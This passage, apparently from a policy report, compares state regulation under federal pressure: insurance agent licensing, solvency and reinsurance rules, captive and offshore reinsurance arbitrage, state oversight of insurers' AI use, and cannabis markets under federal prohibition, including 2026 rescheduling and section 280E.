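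Passing the laws did not prove that states enforced them. GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (1992) found that the accreditation program's standards were mostly general, that review teams interpreted them permissively, and that the program paid too little attention to whether departments used their powers. Fogel (1993) testified for GAO in *Insurance Regulation* that the program still had "fundamental problems".

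Insurer failures fell from 40 in 1991, involving $45 billion in assets, to seven in 1993, involving $1.4 billion. The accreditation program probably caused little of this sudden drop, because it was new and many of the weakest companies had already failed. The share of insurers rated A or B by Weiss Research, a strict rating firm, rose only from 16.2 to 19 percent.

Federal supervision also probably would not have prevented the failures. The federal government insured and largely supervised savings and loan associations, and more than a thousand of them failed between 1986 and 1995.

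### The 1999 ultimatum on agent licensing

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is a clearer case of conditional preemption because it set a threshold and a deadline. Insurance agents needed a separate license in each state where they sold policies, often with different forms and training requirements. If fewer than 29 states adopted uniform or reciprocal licensing by November 12, 2002, the act would create a national licensing body, the National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers (NARAB), and displace certain state licensing laws.

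States chose reciprocity, which was easier than uniformity. A reciprocal state had to license an agent from another state who submitted a request, a copy of the home state application, proof of good standing and a fee. It also had to accept the home state's continuing education rules and could not add any other requirement based on residence.

At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Representative Paul Kanjorski reminded states that half of the three years had passed. By June 2001, 35 legislatures had passed laws meant to comply, and bills were pending in ten more states, according to Insurance Journal's *NARAB Requirement for Licensing Reciprocity Surpassed* (2001). Insurance Journal (2002) reported that the NAIC certified 35 states as reciprocal before the deadline.

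But California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, which made up nearly 30 percent of the market, had not acted (PropertyCasualty360, *Agency Licensing Reform Battle Is Far From Complete*, 2002). The ultimatum depended on the number of states rather than customers, so once 29 had complied, the rest could stay out without penalty. By March 2009 the NAIC had certified 47 jurisdictions, but still not California, Florida or New York. Washington was not certified either.

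The holdouts had a reason to resist full reciprocity besides protecting their own authority. In 2009 only 17 states checked agents' fingerprints against national criminal records, and some of those states would not rely on licenses from states that didn't. California's checks had found convictions for grand theft, forgery and conspiracy that applicants had not disclosed. Under full reciprocity, an agent could have avoided such a check by getting licensed first in a state without one.

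According to NAIC (2023), the absence of large states led to renewed calls for a national body, and in January 2015 Congress created one outright. It would let agents licensed in their home state sell in every other state. The body needed a 13-member board, but by July 2016 President Obama had nominated only ten people and the Senate had acted on none of them (Insurance Journal, 2016). It still wasn't operating in April 2024, more than nine years after Congress created it, according to *NARAB at 25*, an article from a brokers' trade group (Bartlett, 2024).

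### Surplus lines and reinsurance

Congress intervened more directly in surplus lines insurance, which covers unusual risks that licensed insurers won't take. A broker places the policy with an insurer that has no license in the customer's state. Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, if the customer had warehouses in 20 states, the broker might have had to follow 20 sets of rules and divide the premium tax among those states. Under the act, only the customer's home state may regulate the sale or collect the tax.

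The home-state rule took effect in July 2011 and bound every state without requiring state legislation. Congress let states choose whether to share the tax. Nine states joined a compact to do so, but it needed ten to start. A rival agreement operated for a few years with a handful of members and then dissolved. States had little to lose by refusing to share, since each could keep all the tax on customers based in that state.

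The most complete response came on reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. State rules had long required foreign reinsurers to post collateral in the United States. If a French reinsurer took on $100 million of an American insurer's claims, it might have to post $100 million in collateral before the American insurer could count the reinsurance in its accounts. The United States agreed with the European Union, and then with the United Kingdom, to end this requirement for reinsurers that meet certain conditions. Under these "covered agreements," states had until September 1, 2022, to change their laws. After that, the Federal Insurance Office, which Dodd-Frank had created inside the Treasury Department, could declare inconsistent state laws preempted.

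The NAIC revised its model law and regulation in 2019. In August 2022, the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) reported that Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands were still working on their regulations. By September 22, all 56 jurisdictions had adopted the necessary rules, according to the NAIC.

Besides the threat of federal preemption, the states faced pressure from the NAIC, which had made the revisions an accreditation standard, enforced from January 2023. A Hawaii bill, *Relating to Credit for Reinsurance*, gives both accreditation and federal preemption as reasons to act. The states' record doesn't show which mattered more.

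### Which threats worked

States also responded to the deadline in the McCarran-Ferguson Act itself. By 1950 every state regulated fire insurance rates, and every state but Idaho regulated casualty rates, most of them by following model laws that the NAIC had written with the industry. The episodes differ mainly in what a state stood to lose by doing nothing:

| Subject | Cost to a state that did nothing | States that acted |
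|---|---|---|
| Insurance rates, 1945–1948 | Federal antitrust law would apply to its insurers | All 48 for fire, 47 for casualty |
| Solvency, from 1990 | A possible federal regulator, and duplicate examinations for its insurers | All 50 eventually |
| Agent licensing, 1999–2002 | Nothing, if 29 others complied | 35 by the deadline |
| Sharing surplus lines tax, from 2010 | Nothing | 9 joined the main compact |
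| Reinsurance collateral, to 2022 | Federal preemption of its own law | All 50, plus DC and five territories |

For comparison, in 2004 the NAIC and a group of state legislators wrote a model law on market conduct, meaning how insurers treat their customers. There was no federal threat behind it, and by March 2009 only one state had passed it. NAIC officials told GAO that other states wanted to stay free to regulate as they saw fit.

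The record suggests that how states respond to pressure from Congress depends on the consequences they face. States harmonized their rules almost completely when each state faced a consequence of its own. When the consequence depended on how many states acted nationwide, the largest states waited for others to reach the required number. When Congress only invited cooperation, most states declined.

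These cases are few, and they favor the claim because Congress tends to set deadlines on subjects where an organized industry wants change, and that industry also lobbies the states. In 1945, for example, insurers asked legislatures to regulate their prices because the alternative was prosecution. The counts also measure laws passed rather than what regulators did afterwards. Some industry groups told GAO that even states certified as reciprocal had extra requirements for agents.

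### The optional federal charter

Insurers have also sought to leave state regulation altogether. Webel and Cobb (2005) note in *Insurance Regulation*, a Congressional Research Service history, that people have proposed changes to the system since 1945. One of the most persistent proposals is an optional federal charter, which would let an insurer choose a national regulator in place of the states, much as a bank can choose a national or a state charter. A 2007 bill, the National Insurance Act, would have created the charter and a federal office to supervise the insurers that took it.

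Large life insurers had the most to gain from a choice between federal and state regulation, because they sell much the same product everywhere and compete with banks and mutual funds that can launch a national product more quickly. State regulators, many agents and some smaller insurers opposed the idea. One of their main objections was that federal and state regulators would compete for insurers by lowering their standards. Supporters could reply that insurers already choose their home state, and so their main regulator, and that a federal regulator would at least be responsible for the whole country.

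Both supporters and critics of state insurance regulation could cite the near-collapse of American International Group (AIG) in 2008. State regulators could point out that the losses came largely from a financial products unit they did not supervise. But AIG's state-supervised life insurers had also strained the parent company's cash through their securities lending program. In November 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York authorized $22.5 billion to buy mortgage securities from that program.

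Congress did not create the charter. Dodd-Frank gave the Federal Insurance Office a monitoring role and the power to enforce covered agreements, but no general authority over insurers. That left the states in charge, and critics still question whether they can supervise an increasingly complicated financial industry. In September 2026, the NAIC replied to Senator Elizabeth Warren, defending its oversight of Wall Street's influence over insurers and of insurers' investments in private credit (Claims Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026).

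### Insurers' use of AI

Insurers use AI to set prices, decide whom to cover, handle claims and detect fraud. State regulators treat overseeing these uses as part of their existing job. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026) states that insurance law applies equally whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision.

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that tells insurers to keep a written program for governing their AI systems, covering fairness, transparency and risk. A state insurance commissioner can generally issue such a bulletin without a legislative vote, because it explains existing law rather than changing it. Twenty-five states had adopted it by the end of 2025. The bulletin spread much faster than the market conduct law, even without a federal deadline. This suggests that states will harmonize voluntarily when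 doing so requires little of them.

The count was still about half the states in August 2026, when Ross (2026) interviewed Michael Conway, Colorado's insurance commissioner, in *NAIC summer 2026*. Conway wants the NAIC to write a model law on AI, which legislatures would need to enact. Otherwise, he said, "somebody else will fill that void". Colorado had regulated insurers' use of AI since 2021, despite the industry's initial objections. When the state gave its attorney general broad authority over AI in 2026, it exempted insurers because they already had a regulator. Conway said insurers were "exceptionally happy" about the exemption.

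The NAIC has not adopted a model law on AI. Twelve states have been testing questions for examiners to ask insurers about their AI systems, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the association is expanding the pilot. The National Council of Insurance Legislators' *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026) encourages states to legislate on the subject and to coordinate with one another.

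State insurance regulators also have a legal argument against a federal AI moratorium that other state regulators lack. In a December 4, 2025 letter to congressional leaders, NAIC (2025) argued that a general moratorium would not specifically relate to insurance. If so, state laws on insurers' use of AI would override it under the McCarran-Ferguson Act. NAIC also objected that earlier moratorium drafts defined AI so broadly that they could cover ordinary spreadsheets.

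The argument is sound but limited, and the NAIC does not seem to rely on it. In the same letter, it asked Congress to exempt insurance explicitly, to avoid years of uncertainty in court. In its March 2026 paper, the association warned that moratorium proposals "would preempt effective state insurance regulation", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they would not apply to insurance.

Reverse preemption might also protect only some of the states' rules. *Trump's AI Order and McCarran Ferguson*, by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland on JD Supra, points out that the act protects regulation of the "business of insurance", not everything an insurer does. Courts consider whether a practice spreads policyholders' risk, is integral to the relationship between insurer and customer, and is confined to the insurance industry. Pricing and claims decisions would probably qualify, but an insurer's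 use of AI to hire staff or write advertisements might not. However, the Supreme Court developed those tests for the antitrust exemption, and in *Fabe* it read the reverse preemption clause more broadly, so states may have more room to regulate than the firm suggests.

Congress could settle the matter by stating in one sentence that a moratorium applies to the business of insurance. California, New York and Illinois can't use the argument for their frontier AI laws in any case, because those laws regulate AI developers rather than insurance.

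## Captive reinsurance and the shifting of insurance liabilities

State insurance regulators rely on one another's supervision. In the early 2000s, life insurers began to exploit that reliance by moving liabilities from the companies that sold policies to captive reinsurers, which belonged to the same group but followed lighter rules in another state or offshore. This is probably the best-measured case of arbitrage between state regulators, because insurers must report their reinsurance deals every year. *Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2016) used those reports to trace the liabilities.

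### Reserves and reinsurance

A life insurer collects premiums now and pays most claims years later. Regulators therefore make it record a reserve, a liability equal to a cautious estimate of what it will owe on the policies it has sold. The insurer must hold assets at least equal to its reserves, and any assets beyond that are its capital. A higher reserve requirement ties up more of the owners' money.

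An insurer can cede some of its liabilities to a reinsurer, meaning that it pays the reinsurer to take them on. If its regulator gives it credit for the reinsurance, the insurer can hold lower reserves, though it still owes the policyholders if the reinsurer doesn't pay. The risk leaves the insurer's corporate group if the reinsurer is independent, but stays in the group if the reinsurer is a captive, which the group owns.

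Koijen and Yogo trace the boom in captives to two changes in the rules. The NAIC's Regulation XXX (2000) and Regulation AXXX (2003) required much higher reserves on new term life policies, which cover a fixed number of years, and on some universal life policies. Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the ordinary standards for company accounts, required much less. In 2002, South Carolina began letting life insurers set up captives, which could use GAAP.

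### How a captive frees capital

The supplement to the article, Koijen and Yogo (2016), in *Supplement to "Shadow Insurance"*, works through a small example:

1. An insurer starts with $10 in bonds and sells term life policies for $100. Its state requires a reserve of $110, which uses up all its capital.
2. The insurer pays its captive $100 to take over the policies.
3. The insurer's regulator gives credit only if the captive provides $110 in collateral. The captive puts $90 of bonds in a trust and obtains a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay up to $20.
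4. The captive records a reserve of only $90, as GAAP allows. It has $10 in cash left over, which it can pay to the parent company as a dividend.

| | Assets | Reserve | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer before the sale | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Insurer after the sale | $110 | $110 | $0 |
| Insurer after the transfer | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Captive after the transfer | $100 | $90 | $10 |

The transfer leaves the group with the same $110 in assets and the same policies, but its reported capital rises from zero to $20. If the captive pays out its spare $10, the group has $100 backing policies for which the insurer's state required $110.

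Whether policyholders are worse off depends on the size of the claims and the terms of the letter of credit. If the claims cost $90, nobody loses. If they cost $105, the captive spends its $90 and draws $15 from the bank. But suppose the bank will pay only if the parent company guarantees the money, and the parent is already in financial trouble. If the bank doesn't pay, the insurer still owes the remaining $15 and has only $10 of its own, so policyholders are $5 short.

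### Why states invited captives

States competed for captives because they brought jobs and tax revenue. South Carolina in 2004 and Vermont in 2007 added a special type of captive for financing reserves, and by 2013 twenty-six states had captive laws of some kind. Vermont required as little as $250,000 in capital and let captives count letters of credit as assets. Iowa also hosted captives.

The host state took on little of the risk. If a captive failed, its liabilities went back to the insurer that had sold the policies. If that insurer failed too, they fell on the guaranty funds of the states where the policyholders lived. South Carolina could therefore gain jobs from a captive whose failure would mostly hurt people elsewhere.

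### Why the policyholder's state could not easily stop it

A single deal could involve three states: the insurer's home state, the captive's host state and the state where the policyholder lived. The insurer's home state decided whether to give credit for the reinsurance. Under a section of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, reproduced in Justia's *Regulation of credit for reinsurance and reinsurance agreements* (2021), no other state may deny the credit once an accredited home state has recognized it. Every state is accredited, so the policyholder's state could not reject a deal that the insurer's home state had approved.

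Other states also had trouble finding out what a captive held, because captives' financial statements were confidential even from regulators outside the host state. A companion section of the 2010 act, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, makes a reinsurer's home state, if accredited, solely responsible for regulating its solvency and bars other states from demanding additional financial information.

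These provisions spare insurers from arguing over the same reinsurance in 50 states. They can't have started the captive boom, because growth had already accelerated between 2006 and 2009. But they removed a possible remedy shortly before New York began investigating. A home state could still refuse credit, but the insurance group might then do more of its business through a company based elsewhere.

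### How much insurers moved

Koijen and Yogo collected the reinsurance agreements that US life insurers reported for 2002 to 2012. They defined a shadow reinsurer as one that belonged to the insurer's group, had no rating from A.M. Best, and was not subject to the reporting and capital rules of the insurer's home state. This excludes some captives that followed those rules.

By that definition, Koijen and Yogo calculated, shadow reinsurers held $11 billion of insurers' liabilities in 2002 and $364 billion in 2012. Over the same period, the amount ceded by insurers that used them rose from 2 cents to 25 cents of every dollar insured. Only 78 of 521 companies used shadow reinsurers in 2012, but they had nearly half the market. Koijen and Yogo found that Metropolitan Life had ceded a net $39.1 billion, nearly three times its capital, but the MetLife group as a whole had ceded only $5.7 billion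 to outsiders.

The lower costs probably reached customers. Koijen and Yogo compared quotes for ten-year, $1 million policies for 30-year-old men and modeled how prices and captives affect the market. They estimated that without captives, the average company using them would have charged 10.4 percent more in 2012, and the industry would have sold 7 percent less life insurance. They assumed that companies with captives had no unmeasured cost advantage. If those companies did have one, the estimate overstates the effect of captives.

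Estimating the risk required stronger assumptions, because most captives' accounts were secret. Koijen and Yogo assumed that shadow reinsurers had no capital of their own and that the policies they took on were as risky as those the insurers kept. Adding the liabilities back then reduces an insurer's capital ratio in proportion. If a quarter of the liabilities have moved, a reported ratio of 208 percent becomes 156 percent (208 × 0.75), very close to the average in Koijen and Yogo:

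| 2012 | As reported | With ceded liabilities added back |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio, average user | 208% | 155% |
| A.M. Best rating, average user | A | B+ |
| Ten-year chance of default, average user | About 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Expected loss, whole industry | $4.9 billion | $14.4 billion |

This capital ratio is A.M. Best's, so it can't be compared with the regulatory triggers for risk-based capital. The $14.4 billion loss would be about 26 percent of the most that state guaranty funds could raise over ten years.

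The best public evidence for the assumption about capital comes from the accounts of eight captives, which Iowa released. Under the rules for ordinary insurers, six had significantly negative capital in 2013 and 2014, and the eight had combined capital of minus $2.7 billion in 2014. But that measure assumes the strict reserve rules are correct. The captive in the worked example has $10 of capital under GAAP and minus $10 under those rules, because it holds $100 against a required $110. Iowa's figures show that insurers used the lighter rules heavily, but they don't show that claims would go unpaid.

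The default estimates are therefore most useful for measuring the danger if the strict rules were right. A.M. Best did not rate companies with captives lower than similar companies without them, which could mean that the captives were safe or that the rating agency had missed the risk. Koijen and Yogo say they can't tell conclusively whether captives offset inefficient requirements or increased expected losses.

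### New York's investigation

The New York Department of Financial Services had more information than the economists because it could order life insurers based in the state to provide details of their captive deals. It published its findings in June 2013 under Benjamin Lawsky, who later oversaw the BitLicense. The department examined 80 insurers and found that 17 used such deals, according to the Washington Examiner's *NY faults 17 life insurers for shifting risks*.

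The 17 insurers and their affiliates had at least $48 billion in such deals. Their annual statements did not disclose the parent company guarantees behind $38 billion of that. Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Says Life Insurers' Use of 'Shadow Insurance' Could Hurt Policyholders* (2013) reports that some host states accepted what the department called "hollow assets" and "naked parental guarantees" as collateral. A captive backed only by its parent's promise gives policyholders no help when the whole group is failing. The department cited no case of an unpaid claim.

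Lawsky called the practice a "regulatory race to the bottom" and urged states to consider a national moratorium on new approvals. New York had stopped approving similar deals in October 2011, but its $48 billion was only about an eighth of Koijen and Yogo's national total, which was defined differently. Even so, MetLife's chief executive called the investigation "an important factor" in the company's closer look at its offshore reinsurer, according to Financial Advisor's *New York Faults Life Insurers In Regulatory 'Race to Bottom'* (2013).

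### Were the old reserves too high?

Defenders of captives mainly argued that Regulation XXX required insurers to hold far more in reserves than they would ever pay out, so captives corrected a regulatory error. In *The Economics and Regulation of Captive Reinsurance in Life Insurance*, a paper on the website of the life insurers' trade association, Harrington (2015) says the reserve rules spurred the growth of captives and describes captives' potential efficiencies and risks.

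The defense has merit. GAAP reserves were closer to the expected cost of claims than the required reserves were, and the NAIC eventually replaced the old formula. Customers also benefited if prices did fall by a tenth.

Regulation XXX does not explain all of the shift. It did not apply to annuities, which are contracts that typically pay a retirement income, yet annuity liabilities ceded within insurance groups rose from $91 billion in 2007 to $197 billion in 2012. Koijen and Yogo suggest that insurers were smoothing out reserve requirements that had jumped during the financial crisis.

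Captives were also a poor way to correct an excessive rule. The companies using them had, on average, more than four times the liabilities of the companies that didn't, so smaller competitors were more likely to have to meet the full requirement. Each group also privately agreed with a regulator on its own lower level of backing, whereas changing the rule would have set one level for everyone.

### Actuarial Guideline 48

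In December 2014 the NAIC adopted Actuarial Guideline 48 instead of imposing a moratorium. The guideline applied to new deals from January 1, 2015. Buchich, Rahill and Shaw (2015) explain that before the guideline there was no uniform way to calculate a realistic reserve and no rule about which assets had to back it.

NAIC's *Actuarial Guideline XLVIII* (2016) divides the required reserve into two parts. The first is a realistic amount that the insurer calculates by a standard method. The insurer or its captive must back this amount with safe assets, mainly cash and approved securities. Letters of credit and securities issued by the insurer's own group don't count. The captive can back the rest of the reserve with any form of security the regulator accepts.

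If the method produced $95 in the worked example, the captive would have to move $5 of its spare cash into the trust. It could still cover the remaining $15 with a letter of credit, but it would have only $5 left to pay out instead of $10.

The guideline works through the actuary who certifies the insurer's reserves. If the insurer or another insurer in its group has a deal that violates the standard, the actuary must issue a qualified opinion, which formally records a reservation. Regulators already had authority over these opinions, so they didn't need 50 legislatures to act or the captive's host state to change its law.

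The NAIC later turned the standard into a model regulation and made it a condition of accreditation. By August 2025, 42 jurisdictions had implemented the regulation and nine still relied on the guideline, according to NAIC's *Captive Insurance Companies*. Neither step covered policies issued before 2015 that were already in captive arrangements, because the guideline had exempted them.

Since 2020, states have also required principle-based reserving for new life policies. It replaces much of the old fixed formula with calculations that use an insurer's own experience and simulated economic conditions. The NAIC says this has "substantially reduced the incentive" to use captives for life insurance reserves. That is plausible because the new method narrows the gap between the required and the realistic reserve, but the NAIC gives no figure for the decline.

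### The growth of offshore reinsurance

At the end of 2025, US life insurers had ceded $1.06 trillion in general account reserves, which mostly back guaranteed benefits, to offshore companies. This was nearly 52 percent of the general account reserves they had ceded, and the offshore share exceeded the domestic share for the first time, according to The Star's *US life insurers push more risk offshore* (2026). Across all types of account, Bermuda had 40.5 percent of the business and the Cayman Islands had 2.8 percent. The rating firm's figures in Cayman Independent's *Cayman's offshore reinsurance share edges higher* (2026) are similar, at 39.9 and 2.3 percent.

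These totals don't show that the old captives simply moved abroad. Bermuda, Barbados and the Cayman Islands already had 46 percent of reinsurance within insurance groups in 2012, while South Carolina and Vermont had 19 percent. Guideline 48 also covers only certain life policies, while annuities account for much of the offshore business. Many of the reinsurers are now independent, so deals with them can transfer risk in a way that a captive can't. The ten largest such deals in 2025 covered more than $107 billion in reserves, up from $35 billion in 2024.

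Insurers still use captives, though. CNO, for example, has moved three blocks of reserves to its own Bermuda captive in three years, according to *CNO moves Colonial Penn reserves to Bermuda in third captive deal* (Rosanes, 2026).

The attraction is still a difference in reserve rules. Offshore regulators may let an insurer calculate its reserve from the return it expects on its actual investments, which is often higher than the return US rules assume. An insurer that owes $100 in ten years needs $61.39 today if it earns 5 percent a year, but only $55.84, or 9 percent less, if it earns 6 percent. If the investments earn less than the expected 6 percent, the smaller reserve will fall short and the insurer will have to make up the difference.

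A small error would matter at this scale. If the $1.06 trillion were 5 percent too low, the shortfall would be $53 billion.

State regulators responded with Actuarial Guideline 55, which requires insurers to test whether the assets behind certain offshore and captive deals are sufficient. Eighty insurers submitted the first reports in the second quarter of 2026. Hilton (2026), in *Regulators*, reports that many blocks of annuities had lower reserves after the transfer than before, but that regulators had reached "no firm conclusions" about whether those reserves were adequate. Regulators are also working on tighter capital standards for business ceded to the Cayman Islands, according to Kent (2026), in *US regulators seek tighter rules for offshore life reinsurance*.

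Some of the pressure comes from competitors. Marc Rowan, who runs the investment firm Apollo, said that $150 billion in reserves had moved to the Cayman Islands "with a fraction of the capital" that the United States or Bermuda would require, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Offshore reinsurance booms as regulators play catch-up*. Apollo owns Athene, a large annuity seller that reinsures in Bermuda, so Apollo would gain from stricter treatment of the Cayman Islands. A 2.8 percent share implies less than $100 billion, well below Rowan's figure.

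### What the arbitrage required

The arbitrage depended first on insurers being able to move a liability without moving the customer. A reinsurance contract can shift billions of dollars in liabilities to Vermont or Barbados while the policyholder stays in New York and keeps paying the same company. Companies could not avoid New York's BitLicense this way, because it applied to companies that served New Yorkers, wherever they were based.

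Strict reserve rules created the demand for captives, but insurers could not use captives on a large scale until states such as South Carolina passed laws to accommodate them. Such states were easy to find because they received the benefits while other states bore most of the risk.

Finally, other regulators had to recognize the arrangement. A Vermont captive would have been useless to a New York insurer if New York had refused to give credit for it. More than 70 jurisdictions now have captive laws, so persuading one host to tighten its rules would probably just send the business to another. Recognition is easier to control because the insurer's own regulator decides whether to grant it. Guideline 48 used that power to change what a captive had to hold, wherever it was located, before the insurer's reserves could pass without qualification.

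## Cannabis legalization under a federal ban

Cannabis companies can't legally move their products between states, whereas life insurers could move billions of dollars in liabilities to another state without their customers moving. Federal law bans the cannabis trade, and states that have legalized cannabis require their shops to sell only what businesses licensed in that state have grown and processed. A company in ten states therefore needs ten sets of farms, factories and suppliers.

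Cannabis is the most fragmented of the three industries, and its costs are the easiest to attribute to the wrong cause. Differences between state rules create some costs, but the ban on trade between states and the conflict with federal law create much larger ones.

### Federal prohibition and state legalization

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Congress put marijuana, the act's name for cannabis, in Schedule I, which is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Growing, selling or possessing it became a federal crime.

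California voters legalized medical cannabis in 1996 despite the federal ban. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), two California patients argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not cover homegrown cannabis for a patient's own use. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3, reasoning that homegrown cannabis could affect supply and demand in the national market. Congress can therefore ban cannabis even where a state allows it and nobody sells it.

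However, Congress can't make the states help enforce the federal ban. The rule against commandeering lets a state drop its own penalties and leave enforcement to federal agents. State and local police make nearly all marijuana arrests in the United States, so a state that stops arresting people ends most of the enforcement within its borders.

The Justice Department then had to decide how much of the remaining enforcement to take on. In August 2013, Deputy Attorney General James Cole sent prosecutors a memorandum listing eight priorities, such as keeping cannabis away from children and criminal gangs. Prosecutors could generally leave enforcement to states that regulated their industries well. One of the priorities was to stop cannabis from leaving states where it was legal, which gave those states a strong reason to keep it within their borders. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the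 memorandum in January 2018, but no wave of prosecutions against licensed businesses followed.

Medical programs have firmer protection because, since fiscal year 2015, a rider to the Justice Department's annual budget has barred it from using the money to prevent states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. The rider does not cover recreational (adult-use) sales, and medical sales remain a federal crime. If Congress let the rider lapse, prosecutors could in principle charge a medical grower for sales made while it was in force, since they usually have five years to bring federal charges.

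### Rescheduling in 2026

President Trump ordered the attorney general to complete the rescheduling of marijuana. On April 28, 2026, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the act, published a final rule moving some cannabis to Schedule III, a less restrictive category. The rule covers cannabis under a state medical license and any marijuana-containing drug that the Food and Drug Administration has approved. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) counts 40 states with medical programs.

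All other marijuana stays in Schedule I. Mondaq's *dea final order creates federal pathway for medical marijuana* points out that adult-use businesses therefore remain illegal under federal law. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *The case for interstate marijuana commerce right now* counted 24 adult-use states in early 2024. Ballot measures to legalize adult use in Florida, North Dakota and South Dakota failed that November.

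A medical cannabis business can now register with DEA, and its state license is conclusive evidence that the state has authorized it. If the state suspends the license, the federal registration is suspended automatically. A registered business can follow its state's rules on packaging, security and disposal instead of the federal ones, and only has to add a federal warning to the label where one applies.

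The DEA will buy each registered grower's crop at a nominal price and sell it back at the same price plus a fee, because a 1961 drug treaty requires a government agency to buy the harvest.

The rule makes medical cannabis federally lawful but sets no national limit on potency or contaminants. It removes one obstacle to a national market, but states can keep their export bans because the rule lets growers transfer cannabis only within the limits of their state licenses.

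Rescheduling adult-use cannabis depends on a separate proceeding on DEA's proposal to move all marijuana to Schedule III. According to JURIST's *US reschedules medical cannabis to Schedule III, easing federal restrictions*, the agency ended the hearing process it had begun under President Biden and scheduled a new one for June 29. DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) lists transcripts for 11 days of hearings. Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that by November 6 both sides had filed final briefs and were waiting for the judge's decision. Opponents argued that the government's procedural flaws were fatal to the proposal.

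The medical rule is in dispute too. Cannabis companies sued in November over its requirements, and DEA is contesting the suits, according to two newsletters (Angell, 2026, *Cannabis companies sue DEA over rescheduling requirements*; Angell, 2026, *DEA pushes back on cannabis biz lawsuits over rescheduling rules*).

### Sealed state markets

While cannabis was wholly illegal under federal law, no federal agency set standards for it. Each state wrote its own, and these differ in technical details that customers are unlikely to notice. These were three states' limits in 2024. THC is the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, and cadmium is a toxic metal that the plant absorbs from soil.

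| | California | Massachusetts | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| THC per serving of an edible | 10 mg | 5 mg | 10 mg |
| THC per package of edibles | 100 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg |
| Cadmium in products for inhaling, per gram | 0.2 micrograms | 0.2 micrograms | 0.82 micrograms |

Washington allowed about four times as much cadmium as the other two, and Massachusetts allowed half as much THC per serving. Other states limit the potency of the plant. Vermont's 2020 legalization law, for example, banned the sale of flower (the dried buds people smoke) with more than 30 percent THC, while California had no such cap.

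These limits don't conflict, so a company could follow the strictest rule everywhere, as a frontier AI developer might with the Illinois audit. A package of twenty 5-milligram gummies would satisfy the THC limits in all three states, and cannabis that meets California's cadmium limit would pass in Washington. Labels are harder to standardize because states require their own warnings and symbols, but printing different labels is cheap.

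The ban on interstate trade costs cannabis companies far more than the differences between state rules do. Suppose a company sells edibles in three states, and one factory with fixed costs of $3 million a year could supply all of them. Because products can't cross state lines, the company runs three factories for $9 million. Legal interstate trade would save it $6 million, less perhaps $500,000 for shipping. If designing labels and following product rules costs $150,000 per state, a single national standard with the borders still closed would save $300,000, about a twentieth as much.

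The figures are invented, and a company with cheap factories and complicated products would have a different ratio. But uniform rules would not let any company close a factory. Many brands avoid the expense of running factories by licensing their names and recipes to a local producer in each state, because recipes can legally cross state lines. The brand owner then gives up some profit and some control over quality.

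The ban on interstate sales also keeps production away from the places best suited to it. Growers in cold states pay for indoor lighting and heating, while those in southern Oregon can grow cannabis outdoors. Oregon's regulator estimated in 2019 that licensed businesses held more than six years' supply for the state, none of which they could legally sell elsewhere. Prices diverge as a result. In 2023 an ounce of flower sold for less than $100 on average in Michigan, while Illinois shops commonly charged more than twice that. Taxes and Illinois's tighter limits on the number of growers explain some of the gap, but in an ordinary market Michigan growers would have shipped cannabis to Illinois until the gap narrowed.

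Differences between states' cannabis rules may cost companies less now than they would if interstate trade were allowed. A Massachusetts limit on gummies matters little to a California factory that can't ship there, but it would matter much more if the factory could. The Reason Foundation, which favors interstate trade, expects the states' separate approaches to act as technical barriers once trade begins, and wants federal agencies to reduce them.

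### Section 280E and the banking problem

The problems cannabis companies most familiarly complain about, tax and banking, result from the federal ban. They would exist even if there were no differences between state laws.

Congress added section 280E to the tax code in 1982, after a drug dealer persuaded the Tax Court to let him deduct his business expenses. The section denies deductions and credits to any business that traffics in Schedule I or II drugs. A cannabis company can still subtract the cost of producing or buying its goods, but not expenses such as advertising, office rent or the wages of shop staff.

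Suppose the three-state edibles company has $20 million in revenue, $12 million in production costs and $6 million in other expenses. Its profit before tax is $2 million:

| | Ordinary company | Under section 280E |
|---|---|---|
| Income subject to tax | $2 million | $8 million |
| Federal tax at 21% | $420,000 | $1.68 million |
| Profit after tax | $1.58 million | $320,000 |

Section 280E costs the company $1.26 million a year, about four times the $300,000 that a single national product standard would save it. If its other expenses rose by $500,000, its profit would fall to $1.5 million, but it would still owe $1.68 million in tax.

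The April rule exempts state medical licensees from section 280E, since their cannabis is no longer in Schedule I or II. Adult-use sales remain subject to it, so a company that sells both medical and adult-use cannabis will have to separate its expenses. DEA also encouraged the Treasury to consider relief for earlier years and advised licensees to consult tax lawyers about how the change applies to them.

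Banks avoid cannabis for a related reason. Money from cannabis sales is the proceeds of a federal crime even when a state has licensed the seller, so a bank that accepts it risks a money laundering charge. Treasury guidance from 2014 lets banks serve cannabis businesses if they monitor each one closely and keep filing suspicious activity reports on it, even when it obeys state law. Many banks decided the customers were not worth the work. Those that accept them, often small banks and credit unions, can charge high fees. The major card networks don't allow cannabis purchases, so shops handle a lot of cash and pay to guard it. Federal bankruptcy courts also generally turn cannabis companies away.

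An estimate of what the state patchwork costs the cannabis industry will be far too high if it includes these items, because they result from federal law. They would remain even if all fifty states had identical laws, and a change in federal law could remove them all without altering any state rule.

### Evidence from the Washington–Oregon border

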